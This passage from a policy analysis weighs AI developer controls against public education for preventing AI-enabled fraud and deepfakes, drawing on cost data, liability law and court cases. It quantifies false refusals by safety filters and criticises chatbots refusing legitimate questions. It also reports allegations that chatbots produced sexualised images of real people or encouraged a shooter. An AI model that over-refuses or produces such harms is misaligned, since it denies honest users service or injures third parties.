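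The type of education matters too. *Health and Economic Impacts of Eight Different Dietary Salt Reduction Interventions* (Nghiem, Blakely and colleagues, 2015) modelled ways to reduce salt intake in New Zealand. Of the six most feasible, a compulsory 25% cut in the salt in all processed food produced the largest health gain. A media campaign ranked fourth, and dietary counselling, as the country then provided it, ranked last.

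### Comparisons across public health

Salt could be an unusual case, but Chokshi and Farley (2012) compared many kinds of prevention in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Environmental Approaches to Disease Prevention*, using a registry of published evaluations. They separated measures that change people's surroundings, such as a ban on trans fats, from measures that deal with people one at a time, inside or outside a clinic.

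| Type of prevention | Published cost-effectiveness ratios | Share that saved money |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 59 | 46% |
| Person by person, in a clinic | 1,259 | 16% |
| Person by person, outside a clinic | 83 | 13% |

Chokshi and Farley suggest that changing an environment may have a lasting effect after an initial expense, while reaching people individually keeps costing money. They add that many environmental measures are cheap because governments impose them by regulation or producers carry them out centrally, as with folic acid in food. They acknowledge that researchers may have left failed environmental measures unpublished. The three groups also tackled different diseases, so the table does not compare two solutions to the same problem. "Environmental" is also a poor match for developer-side controls, because Chokshi and Farley's New York examples include mass-media campaigns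 against smoking and sugary drinks, which would count as education here.

Masters, Anwar and colleagues (2017), in *Return on investment of public health interventions*, reviewed 52 studies and concluded that legislation brings much higher returns than most other interventions. Their evidence for this is thin. Some studies reported a benefit-cost ratio, which is the benefit for each dollar spent. Others reported the return on investment, which subtracts the dollar spent and so should be exactly one lower. Legislation has the higher median return on one measure, while health promotion, which includes smoking cessation and workplace programmes, has the higher median on the other.

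| Type of measure | Median return on investment | Median benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 46.5 (2 estimates) | 5.8 (2 estimates) |
| Health promotion | 2.2 (12 studies) | 14.4 (3 studies) |

The figure of 46.5 is the midpoint of two estimates from a single American paper, one for a tax on sugary drinks and the other for ending a tax subsidy on advertising unhealthy food to children. One of the two benefit-cost estimates for legislation is for road safety campaigns, which are at least partly education.

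Individual results vary just as much. An Australian programme to prevent falls among people at risk returned $20.60 for each dollar within 18 months. Adding folic acid to American grain returned between $4.30 and $6.10 for each dollar. London's 20 mph zones, which slow every driver, returned between £0.66 and £2.19 for each pound, and did not cover their cost in places with few injuries to prevent. The studies used different time periods and discounted future benefits differently, so ranking them is unreliable, but a targeted programme can clearly return much more than it costs.

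### Modelled and measured effects

All 14 salt evaluations that Hope and colleagues reviewed modelled programmes rather than measuring real ones, and all assumed that the full effect would last. That assumption is reasonable for a legal limit on salt in bread, but it overstates the benefit of a campaign that people forget. If 70% of a campaign's effect persists on average and the model assumes 100%, the true cost per DALY is about 43% higher than the modelled cost.

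Comparisons of AI measures are more likely to have the opposite bias, favoring developer controls over education. Researchers have measured the effect of training in real workplaces, so their results include employees who close the lesson after ten seconds. Estimates of how much harm a developer's control prevents usually start from tests of whether it blocks a request, then rely on an assumption about what the blocked user does next. These comparisons therefore set the measured effect of education against the effect a control's designers hope for. None of these evaluations compares a developer's control with user education for an AI harm, so any ranking for AI has to combine separate figures for the two.

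### What safety filters cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed data on the drawbacks of one control, a filter that stops its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, described in the paper *Constitutional Classifiers*, used separate programs to check requests and answers. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase in refusals could have been due to chance.

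Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for the later version at about 1%. This version needs little extra computing because it checks conversations in two stages. The first test uses signals that the model has already computed while writing its answer, and only suspicious conversations go on to a larger filter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ran the new system on live traffic in December 2025. The first test sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger filter, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

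That 0.05% includes requests the filter was right to flag, so the rate of false refusals is lower. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the original filter's 0.38%, but the improvement is smaller than that suggests, because a system of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic when they ran it themselves.

If a company spent $1 billion a year on computing to answer its users, the first filter would add $237 million a year and the later one about $10 million. Developing and testing a filter also costs money. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the later version. Unlike the computing cost, development and testing costs hardly change when the number of customers doubles.

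A filter against fraud would probably refuse many more honest people than a filter against nerve agents, because few users have an innocent reason to ask about making a nerve agent, while millions want help with an urgent message to a relative or a reminder about an unpaid bill.

### What education costs

The budget for a training programme leaves out much of its cost. Suppose an employer the size of UC San Diego Health, with about 19,500 staff, requires a half-hour security course every year, and an hour of staff time costs $40. The course uses $390,000 of working time a year before the employer pays for any teaching material. Most of that cost recurs each time the course runs, and it doubles if the number of staff doubles. Literacy programmes for the general public have the same kind of cost, but nobody records the hours people spend on them.

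Herley's objection is strongest against advice that demands constant attention, such as inspecting every web address. Once agreed, a rule to call a relative back takes time only when somebody asks for money. Suppose two people spend ten minutes agreeing on the rule, at a cost of $4.83 in time at Herley's wage. If their household has a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing $5,400 to a cloned voice, and the rule prevents 60% of such losses, it saves them $3.24 a year on average and pays for itself in about 18 months. If the chance is one in 10,000, the rule takes about 15 years to pay for itself, and they may well have forgotten it by then.

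Education can be very cheap when the people who need it are easy to identify. DeLiema and colleagues' trial measured the benefit of mailing warnings to earlier victims of mail fraud, but the prices and starting risk used here are invented. Suppose 300 in every 1,000 of these people would otherwise pay a scammer again within four months, and each mailing costs $1. One letter to all 1,000 would keep about 26 people from paying again, at $39 each. Six mailings would keep about 67 from paying again, at $89 each. The five additional mailings would cost $5,000 and protect 41 more people, at about $121 each. That is three times the first letter's cost per person protected, but still far less than most losses to fraud.

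Education can also make people distrust real messages, an error similar to a false refusal. In Geissler and colleagues' experiment, the visual lesson could lead people to distrust roughly six more real photographs for each extra fake they caught. If each mistake costs $4 in lost time, this adds about $24 to the cost of catching each extra fake.

### One million incidents a year

Suppose a country has one million incidents of AI-enabled fraud a year. Education prevents 5% of them and a developer-side control prevents 24%, the same invented percentages used earlier. Education costs $200 million. The control costs $100 million to build and run, and its false refusals cost honest users another $200 million.

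| | Education | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $200 million | $100 million |
| Cost of false refusals | – | $200 million |
| Incidents prevented | 50,000 | 240,000 |
| Cost per incident prevented | $4,000 | $1,250 |

Choosing the control over education would cost $100 million more and prevent 190,000 more incidents, at about $526 for each extra one.

The control keeps its advantage as long as it costs less than $4,000 per incident, or $960 million for 240,000 incidents. The control itself costs $100 million, so it loses its advantage once false refusals cost more than $860 million a year, over four times the assumed amount. The clofibrate trial shows that small harms to many people can add up in this way.

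Whether false refusals would cost the assumed $200 million depends on how often they happen. If users make 100 billion requests a year and the control wrongly refuses 0.05% of them, there are 50 million false refusals, and $200 million works out to $4 each. At $4 each, the control loses its advantage if it wrongly refuses more than 0.215% of requests. A rate of 0.38% would cost $1.52 billion and raise the cost per incident prevented to $6,750. Anthropic's later filter would stay under the 0.215% limit, but its first would exceed it if the 0.38% figure is accurate. A fraud filter would have to be nearly as precise as a weapons filter, even though precision is harder to achieve for fraud.

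Displacement also raises the cost per incident prevented. If displacement rose from 50% to 84%, the control would prevent only about 75,000 incidents, at roughly $4,000 each. It would still prevent more fraud than education does, but it would no longer cost less per incident.

The result also depends on whose costs count. Suppose the state pays for the education and spends nothing on enforcing the control. If 50 million people each spend half an hour on the lessons, their time is worth about $363 million at $14.50 an hour.

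| Costs counted | Education, per incident prevented | Control, per incident prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The state's | $4,000 | $0 |
| The developer's | $0 | $417 |
| Everyone's, except learners' time | $4,000 | $1,250 |
| Everyone's | $11,250 | $1,250 |

The $4,000 figure therefore makes education look better than it should, because the control's figure includes honest users' time and education's does not. If both figures include people's time, the control keeps its advantage as long as false refusals cost less than $2.6 billion.

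A government that already has the control must decide whether to add education. With the control in place, 760,000 incidents still occur. If education prevents 5% of them, it stops 38,000 incidents at a cost of $5,263 each, not counting learners' time. Education is then barely worthwhile if the average loss per incident is $5,400.

The control costs more per incident prevented when the harm is rare, because its costs are largely fixed. Suppose a different fraud causes only 10,000 incidents a year, nearly all aimed at 100,000 staff who approve large payments. A control that costs $100 million and prevents 24% of them would cost almost $42,000 per incident prevented, even with no false refusals. Training those staff at $50 each would cost $5 million. If the training prevented only 5% of the incidents, it would cost $10,000 per incident prevented.

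### Education's benefits beyond one harm

A person who has learned to verify a caller by calling back can resist a scammer who uses a tool no developer controls, or who imitates a voice without AI. Counting only the AI-enabled fraud that education prevents therefore understates education's value.

In a survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, 12% of the scams recorded involved AI or a deepfake. If the million AI-enabled incidents in the invented country are the same share of all its scams, there are also about 7.3 million scams without AI. Education would match the control's $1,250 per incident prevented if it also prevented 1.5% of those, or 110,000 incidents. If it prevented 5% of them, as it does with AI-enabled fraud, its cost would fall to about $480 per incident, well below the control's, but including learners' time would raise it to $1,350.

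Education should be credited with preventing scams that don't use AI only if its lessons apply to them. Teaching people to call back to verify a caller helps against almost any impersonation, but teaching them to spot glitches in cloned voices doesn't help against a human impersonator. General lessons about AI may also help people use chatbots more safely, such as by checking medical advice before acting on it, but an evaluation of fraud prevention would not count that benefit.

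A consent check meant to stop fraud also makes it harder to clone a classmate's voice to humiliate her, so a control can have benefits beyond its original purpose. But Curl and Rozenshtein warn that restrictions can also make AI less useful for legitimate work and encourage people to find workarounds. They recommend strengthening defences where possible, for example with software that finds and repairs security flaws, better ventilation and faster vaccine development. These measures protect people without having to teach them anything, so a government with $200 million for defence should compare education with these defences as well as with the developer's control.

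## Who bears the harm that remains

Even with the developer's control, the invented country still has 760,000 frauds a year. The law may make the developer, a platform or a bank pay for the loss when a control fails, but when education fails, the person who fell for the scam usually bears the loss and is often blamed for not having known better. The two approaches also leave different people unprotected.

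### Which measures widen the gap between groups

In *What types of interventions generate inequalities?* (2013), Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues searched existing reviews for public health measures that had helped well-off people more than poor people. They found some evidence that media campaigns widen the gap in health, and that higher tobacco prices, free resources and structural changes to workplaces narrow it. Workplace smoking bans, however, also seemed to widen the gap. The reviews had no data for many kinds of measure.

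Campbell and colleagues repeat the usual explanation, that advice works better for people with the money and energy to act on it. Small differences between households grow with each step a measure requires. Suppose that 10% of richer households and 30% of poorer ones drop out at each step of setting up and using a family code word. After five steps, 59% of the richer households and 17% of the poorer ones are protected, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. With only one step, the figures would be 90% and 70%, a ratio of 1.3 to 1.

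Later reviews report more mixed results. *The effects of public health policies on health inequalities in high-income countries*, which draws on 29 earlier reviews, found that food subsidies and immunisation narrowed gaps, but other policies had no effect and some appeared to widen them. In *Systematic Review on the Impact of Salt-Reduction Initiatives by Socioeconomic Position*, Contreras Navarro, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) found only eight studies of salt reduction that reported results by income, education or a similar measure. The studies' results vary, as four of them show.

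| Measure | Result by social position |
|---|---|
| UK: voluntary reformulation and a media campaign | Average intake fell by 0.9 g a day, but the gap between groups did not change |
| South Africa: legal limits on salt in processed food | Intake fell by 1.9 g a day in the poorest groups |
| New Mexico: cooking classes | Intake fell only in the highest-income group |
| India: nutrition education for the household's cook | Intake fell by 7.5% in the low-income group, 6% in the middle group and a non-significant 1% in the high-income group |

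The Indian course helped poorer households most, which is the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts. This may be because it taught the person who did the cooking and supplied measuring spoons as well as advice. It was the only randomised trial of the eight, but the researchers measured salt by asking people what they ate, and someone who has just taken a course on salt may under-report it.

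Education can therefore narrow a gap if it reaches poorer people and gives them something they can use. For voice-clone scams, a volunteer could write a son's number on a card by the phone for a widower who lives alone, so that he can call his son to check a suspicious request. Controls can also widen gaps, as when an identity check is harder for honest customers who don't have a passport.

### Who loses money to AI-assisted fraud

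Existing records do not show whether AI-assisted fraud falls mainly on people with less schooling or less knowledge of AI. Age is easier to study. For years, FTC data on all kinds of fraud have shown that younger adults report losses more often, while older adults lose more each time. Which group looks more at risk therefore depends on whether one measures the number of victims or the size of each loss. These figures cover only people who complained and do not separate out fraud that used AI.

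Records of vulnerability are little better. British banks assess whether scam victims were vulnerable, but Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that the share of claims in which they identified a vulnerable victim ranged from 2% to 38% across banks. Differences between the banks' customers are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

AI literacy is especially hard to study after a scam, because victims learn about AI from being scammed. Most people who had lost money to a cloned voice would know about voice cloning by the time they were surveyed. Researchers would need to test a large group's AI literacy first and then see who lost money over the following years. Without such a study, it is plausible but unproven that people who understand AI lose less to AI-assisted fraud.

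### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi originated the principle that whoever could have prevented a harm most cheaply should pay for it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. If the "cheapest cost avoider" has to pay for accidents, it has a reason to prevent every accident that would cost less to prevent than to pay for.

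Deborah Del Mastro could have prevented the loss in the Martinez case with a one-minute phone call, which seems to make her the cheapest cost avoider. But nobody knew beforehand that she would need to make that call, so a campaign would have to reach every household that might get a similar scam call. With the earlier figures for a call-back rule and an annual risk of one household in 10,000, families would spend about $80,000 worth of time for each fraud prevented in the first year.

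Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff (1972) later proposed asking who is best placed to compare the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. A voice-cloning company can estimate how many frauds a consent check would stop and then introduce the check, but a mother who hears what sounds like her daughter crying on the phone is in no position to make that calculation.

| Who could act | Voice-clone fraud | Sexual deepfake |
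|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can require proof of consent, but never sees the payment | Can refuse to make nude images of anyone |
| Platform | Can remove scammers' accounts and advertisements, but not stop a phone call | Can remove copies, usually after people have seen them |
| Bank | Can hold a suspicious payment | Can refuse to handle payments to nudification sites |
| Target | Can call the relative back, if she thinks of it in time | Can do almost nothing beforehand |

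Calabresi's principle clearly supports holding the developer responsible for sexual images made on a hosted service. For voice fraud, it supports holding both the developer and the bank responsible, but the bank is much easier to identify. Unless somebody records the call and the product marks its output, the victim may never learn which product made the voice.

Making developers pay for harm can also lead them to block too much. Suppose a stricter filter would stop one more $5,400 fraud but cause 2,000 more false refusals, each costing an honest user $4. The filter would cost users $8,000 to prevent a $5,400 loss. A developer that had to pay for frauds but not for false refusals would still have a reason to use it, unless enough annoyed customers left.

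Calabresi also wanted the law to spread losses. Losing $5,400 can seriously harm a family, but a bank with a million customers could recover it by charging each of them about half a cent. Loss spreading is a reason to make a large company pay even when it was not the cheapest cost avoider.

### European and British rules in December 2026

No current rule fully follows Calabresi's principle. Each makes someone pay for a particular kind of loss, which gives them a reason to prevent that loss and perhaps to neglect others.

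| Rule | Who pays | For what | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | The developer, plus an importer or representative if the developer is outside the EU | Injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost personal data | Fix weaknesses that could injure someone, but not those that only help fraudsters |
| EU literacy duty | Developers and organisations that use AI | Measures to support their own staff's AI literacy | Run a course, whether or not it works |
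| EU nudification ban | Whoever breaks it | Penalties | Keep safeguards up to date |
| UK fraud reimbursement | The victim's bank and the recipient's bank, half each | Up to £85,000 per claim | Stop suspicious payments and close criminals' accounts |

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products, even without proof that they were careless. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Its preamble, as reproduced by Lexaris, treats AI system providers as manufacturers but does not treat information as a product. Developers may therefore argue that a chatbot's harmful answer is information and falls outside the law.

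Suppose a man uses a poorly protected app to make a fake nude image of a colleague, and she develops depression as a result, which a doctor diagnoses. If a court finds that the app was defective and caused her illness, the developer owes her compensation. The developer cannot reduce the amount by pointing out that the man made the image or by relying on its terms of service.

The directive covers only the types of damage it lists. Humiliation without a medically recognised illness would not qualify, and neither would money sent to a scammer. A European in Del Mastro's position could not use the directive to recover her $5,400 from a cloning company, however weak the company's consent check.

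The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop and supply outside a business. But anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. This could include a nudification site that runs an altered open-weight model. The victim still has to find out who owns the site. If nobody liable can pay, member states may, but need not, set up a special scheme to compensate her.

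National governments also have to write the directive into their own laws by 9 December. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Five countries had made no known public progress.

The EU's AI Act originally required developers and organisations that use AI to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Since the July 2026 amendment, they only have to "take measures to support" it and need not guarantee any particular level, according to the text in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*. The European Commission had wanted to drop the companies' duty altogether, but the Parliament insisted on keeping this weaker form, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Legislators were worried about the burden on smaller firms.

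Even the original duty did little for the targets of misuse. It covered employees and others who operate AI on a company's behalf, so it could require a bank to train its staff but not its customers.

An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), made developers' duties stricter by adding a ban on nudification systems. A developer whose general-purpose image model could foreseeably make nudified pictures needs state-of-the-art safeguards and has to respond when people report ways around them. Penalties for breaking the ban do not compensate the woman in the picture, who has to seek damages under national law.

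### American lawsuits over Grok and other chatbots

US courts are still deciding whether developers must pay when someone misuses a chatbot. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes a proposed class action by four people who say Grok made sexualised images of them. Three of them use X, whose terms require users to bring lawsuits in northern Texas. xAI argued that the three had accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not shown that the three agreed.

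The fourth plaintiff's case shows the limits of relying on terms of service. Her father allegedly used Grok to alter pictures of her, and the complaint does not claim that she used X. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge has since refused to pause the case or move it to Texas. But Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported in July that a judge in New York refused to halt the transfer to Texas of a similar suit that a woman had brought there.

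xAI's terms also make users responsible for what Grok produces for them. In July 2026 the company sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had broken those terms by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. It appears to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over its own system's output, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Such suits may deter some users, but any damages would go to xAI rather than to the people in the images. They also give the company no extra reason to improve its safeguards.

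Other cases test whether product liability law applies to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her son's suicide. The court found that the chatbot was a product because her claims concerned its design, according to the National Law Review. This early ruling only allowed her claims to proceed and did not decide whether the company was liable. Whether chatbots are products is still an open question, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. OpenAI, which faces a group of lawsuits in California, calls ChatGPT a "software based service". If the courts agree, product liability may not apply to it.

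Developers can also invoke free speech or Section 230, a law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Another National Law Review article explains that the *Garcia* court was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but higher courts may disagree.

*Garcia* concerned harm to a user. In a Florida case closer to misuse, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that monitors accounts more closely would find it harder to argue that it could not have known, so liability that depends on knowledge could discourage the monitoring that catches some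 misusers.

State legislators can settle some of these questions more directly. Since August 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users make non-consensual sexualised images. The companies behind them face fines of $500,000. xAI tried and failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

### What happened when British banks had to pay

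Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a scammer tricks someone into making a payment. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. The receiving bank's share was new, and it gave that bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.

Frontier Economics, which evaluated the rule for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), estimates that the value of these scams in the rule's first year was 21% below the 2023 level, a drop of £73 million. The evaluation had no comparison group, because the rule covered every bank at once. But the five banks that had received the most fraud relative to their total payments reduced that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least reduced it by 23% at most. This pattern would be expected if the prospect of paying had changed the banks' behaviour, but unusually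 high rates also tend to fall on their own, which weakens this evidence.

Victims also got more of their money back, although how much more depends on which losses one counts. Over the first 18 months, banks returned 88% of the money in qualifying claims, according to the PSR (2026). Frontier Economics included losses outside the rule, such as some payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, and found that reimbursement rose from 54% to 65%. In a survey by the PSR (2025), only about two in five victims said they had got everything back. Only half of victims seek reimbursement.

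The rule raised banks' costs other than reimbursement, such as fraud prevention and handling claims, by £44–56 million a year. Fraud fell by £73 million, so the net benefit was £17–29 million. The calculation leaves out reimbursement because it moves a loss from the victim to the banks without reducing it.

The rule would cost more than it saved if enough of the fraud it prevented happened anyway by another route. The break-even point for this displacement is somewhere between 23% and 40%. Scams that use international payments, which the rule does not cover, cost personal customers £21 million in 2023 and £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that £39 million increase, displacement was 53% of the estimated £73 million in prevented fraud. Frontier Economics could not estimate how much of the increase the rule caused. It also expects fraud would have grown without the rule, partly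 because of AI, in which case the £73 million understates the benefit.

The British rule would not have helped Del Mastro, because she wired her money to Mexico. The rule also doesn't require AI developers, social media platforms or phone companies to pay anything. But the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) wants technology and telecoms firms to do more, and it plans to publish data on which platforms fraudsters use. A formal consultation on changes to the scheme is due this month, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

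### Whether protection makes people careless

Critics of reimbursement worry that people will take less care if someone else covers their losses, which economists call moral hazard. Developer controls raise a similar worry, because people who believe AI companies block scams may trust a strange call more readily.

The economist W. Kip Viscusi (1984) made this argument about child-resistant caps in *The Lulling Effect*. He found that the caps had no clear benefit on aspirin and that poisonings from other painkillers had increased. He suggested that parents had become less careful. Some parents may well have relaxed, but apparently not enough to cancel the benefit, since the US government later estimated that the caps had saved hundreds of children.

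In Britain, banks may refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly careless, for example by ignoring a specific warning. They rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months, and the PSR sees no sign that people have become significantly less cautious. This is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Also, only 24% of consumers knew in January 2025 that the reimbursement rule existed, so most could not have become less careful because of it.

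Scam victims who got their money back say they are more vigilant, according to FF News. But the scam itself probably made them more careful, and their experience doesn't show how the prospect of a refund would affect people who have never lost money.

Even with a full refund, few people would choose to go through what Del Mastro did, so moral hazard is probably weaker for this kind of fraud than for a risky investment. It hardly arises for sexual deepfakes, because being careful does little to protect the target.

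Companies can also become careless when other people bear the losses from their mistakes. A voice-cloning firm that owes nothing to fraud victims saves money by asking customers to tick a box instead of checking consent. Fraud fell sharply at the British banks that had received the most of it, which suggests that companies' carelessness may matter more than customers'.

### Who ought to be responsible

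The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein (2022) argue in *The i-frame and the s-frame* that focusing on individual behaviour has distracted governments from changing the systems that shape it. Companies have encouraged this focus because it protects them from regulation. The oil company BP, for instance, promoted the idea that each person has a "carbon footprint" to reduce. On this view, an educational campaign about deepfakes can help AI companies even if it teaches people very little, because it presents the problem as the public's lack of knowledge.

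Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) tested part of this argument in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. People supported a carbon tax less when the researchers also offered a mild measure, making green electricity the default choice. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little this measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. Literacy campaigns might similarly weaken support for developer controls less if their organisers published the measured results, such as the 1.7-point improvement at UC San Diego Health.

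The EU's 2026 amendment is a counterexample, since it weakened the literacy duty while tightening developers' duties. But advice can become a legal standard that counts against victims. British customers have to pay attention to relevant warnings, and although banks rarely reject claims for lack of care, one bank did so in more than a quarter of cases. Under the EU's product liability rules, a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault. As more people learn the advice to call a relative back, it becomes easier to blame a victim who didn't call.

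Another worry is that strong developer controls take power away from users. Campbell and colleagues note that critics say structural measures disempower people by playing down their ability to act for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn, in *AI as Normal Technology*, that restricting who may build and run powerful models concentrates power in a few companies. Those companies could then decide what hundreds of millions of people may ask and read their conversations to enforce the decision, and users who disagree couldn't vote them out.

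How serious this objection is depends on what the control blocks. A consent check on voice cloning restricts the customer, but it also gives the person whose voice is being cloned a say in how others use it. The same is true of a ban on sexual images of real people. The objection is much stronger when a chatbot refuses to discuss a drug or a political movement with an adult who wants to understand it, because no one else's consent is at stake and the user loses the chance to judge the answer.
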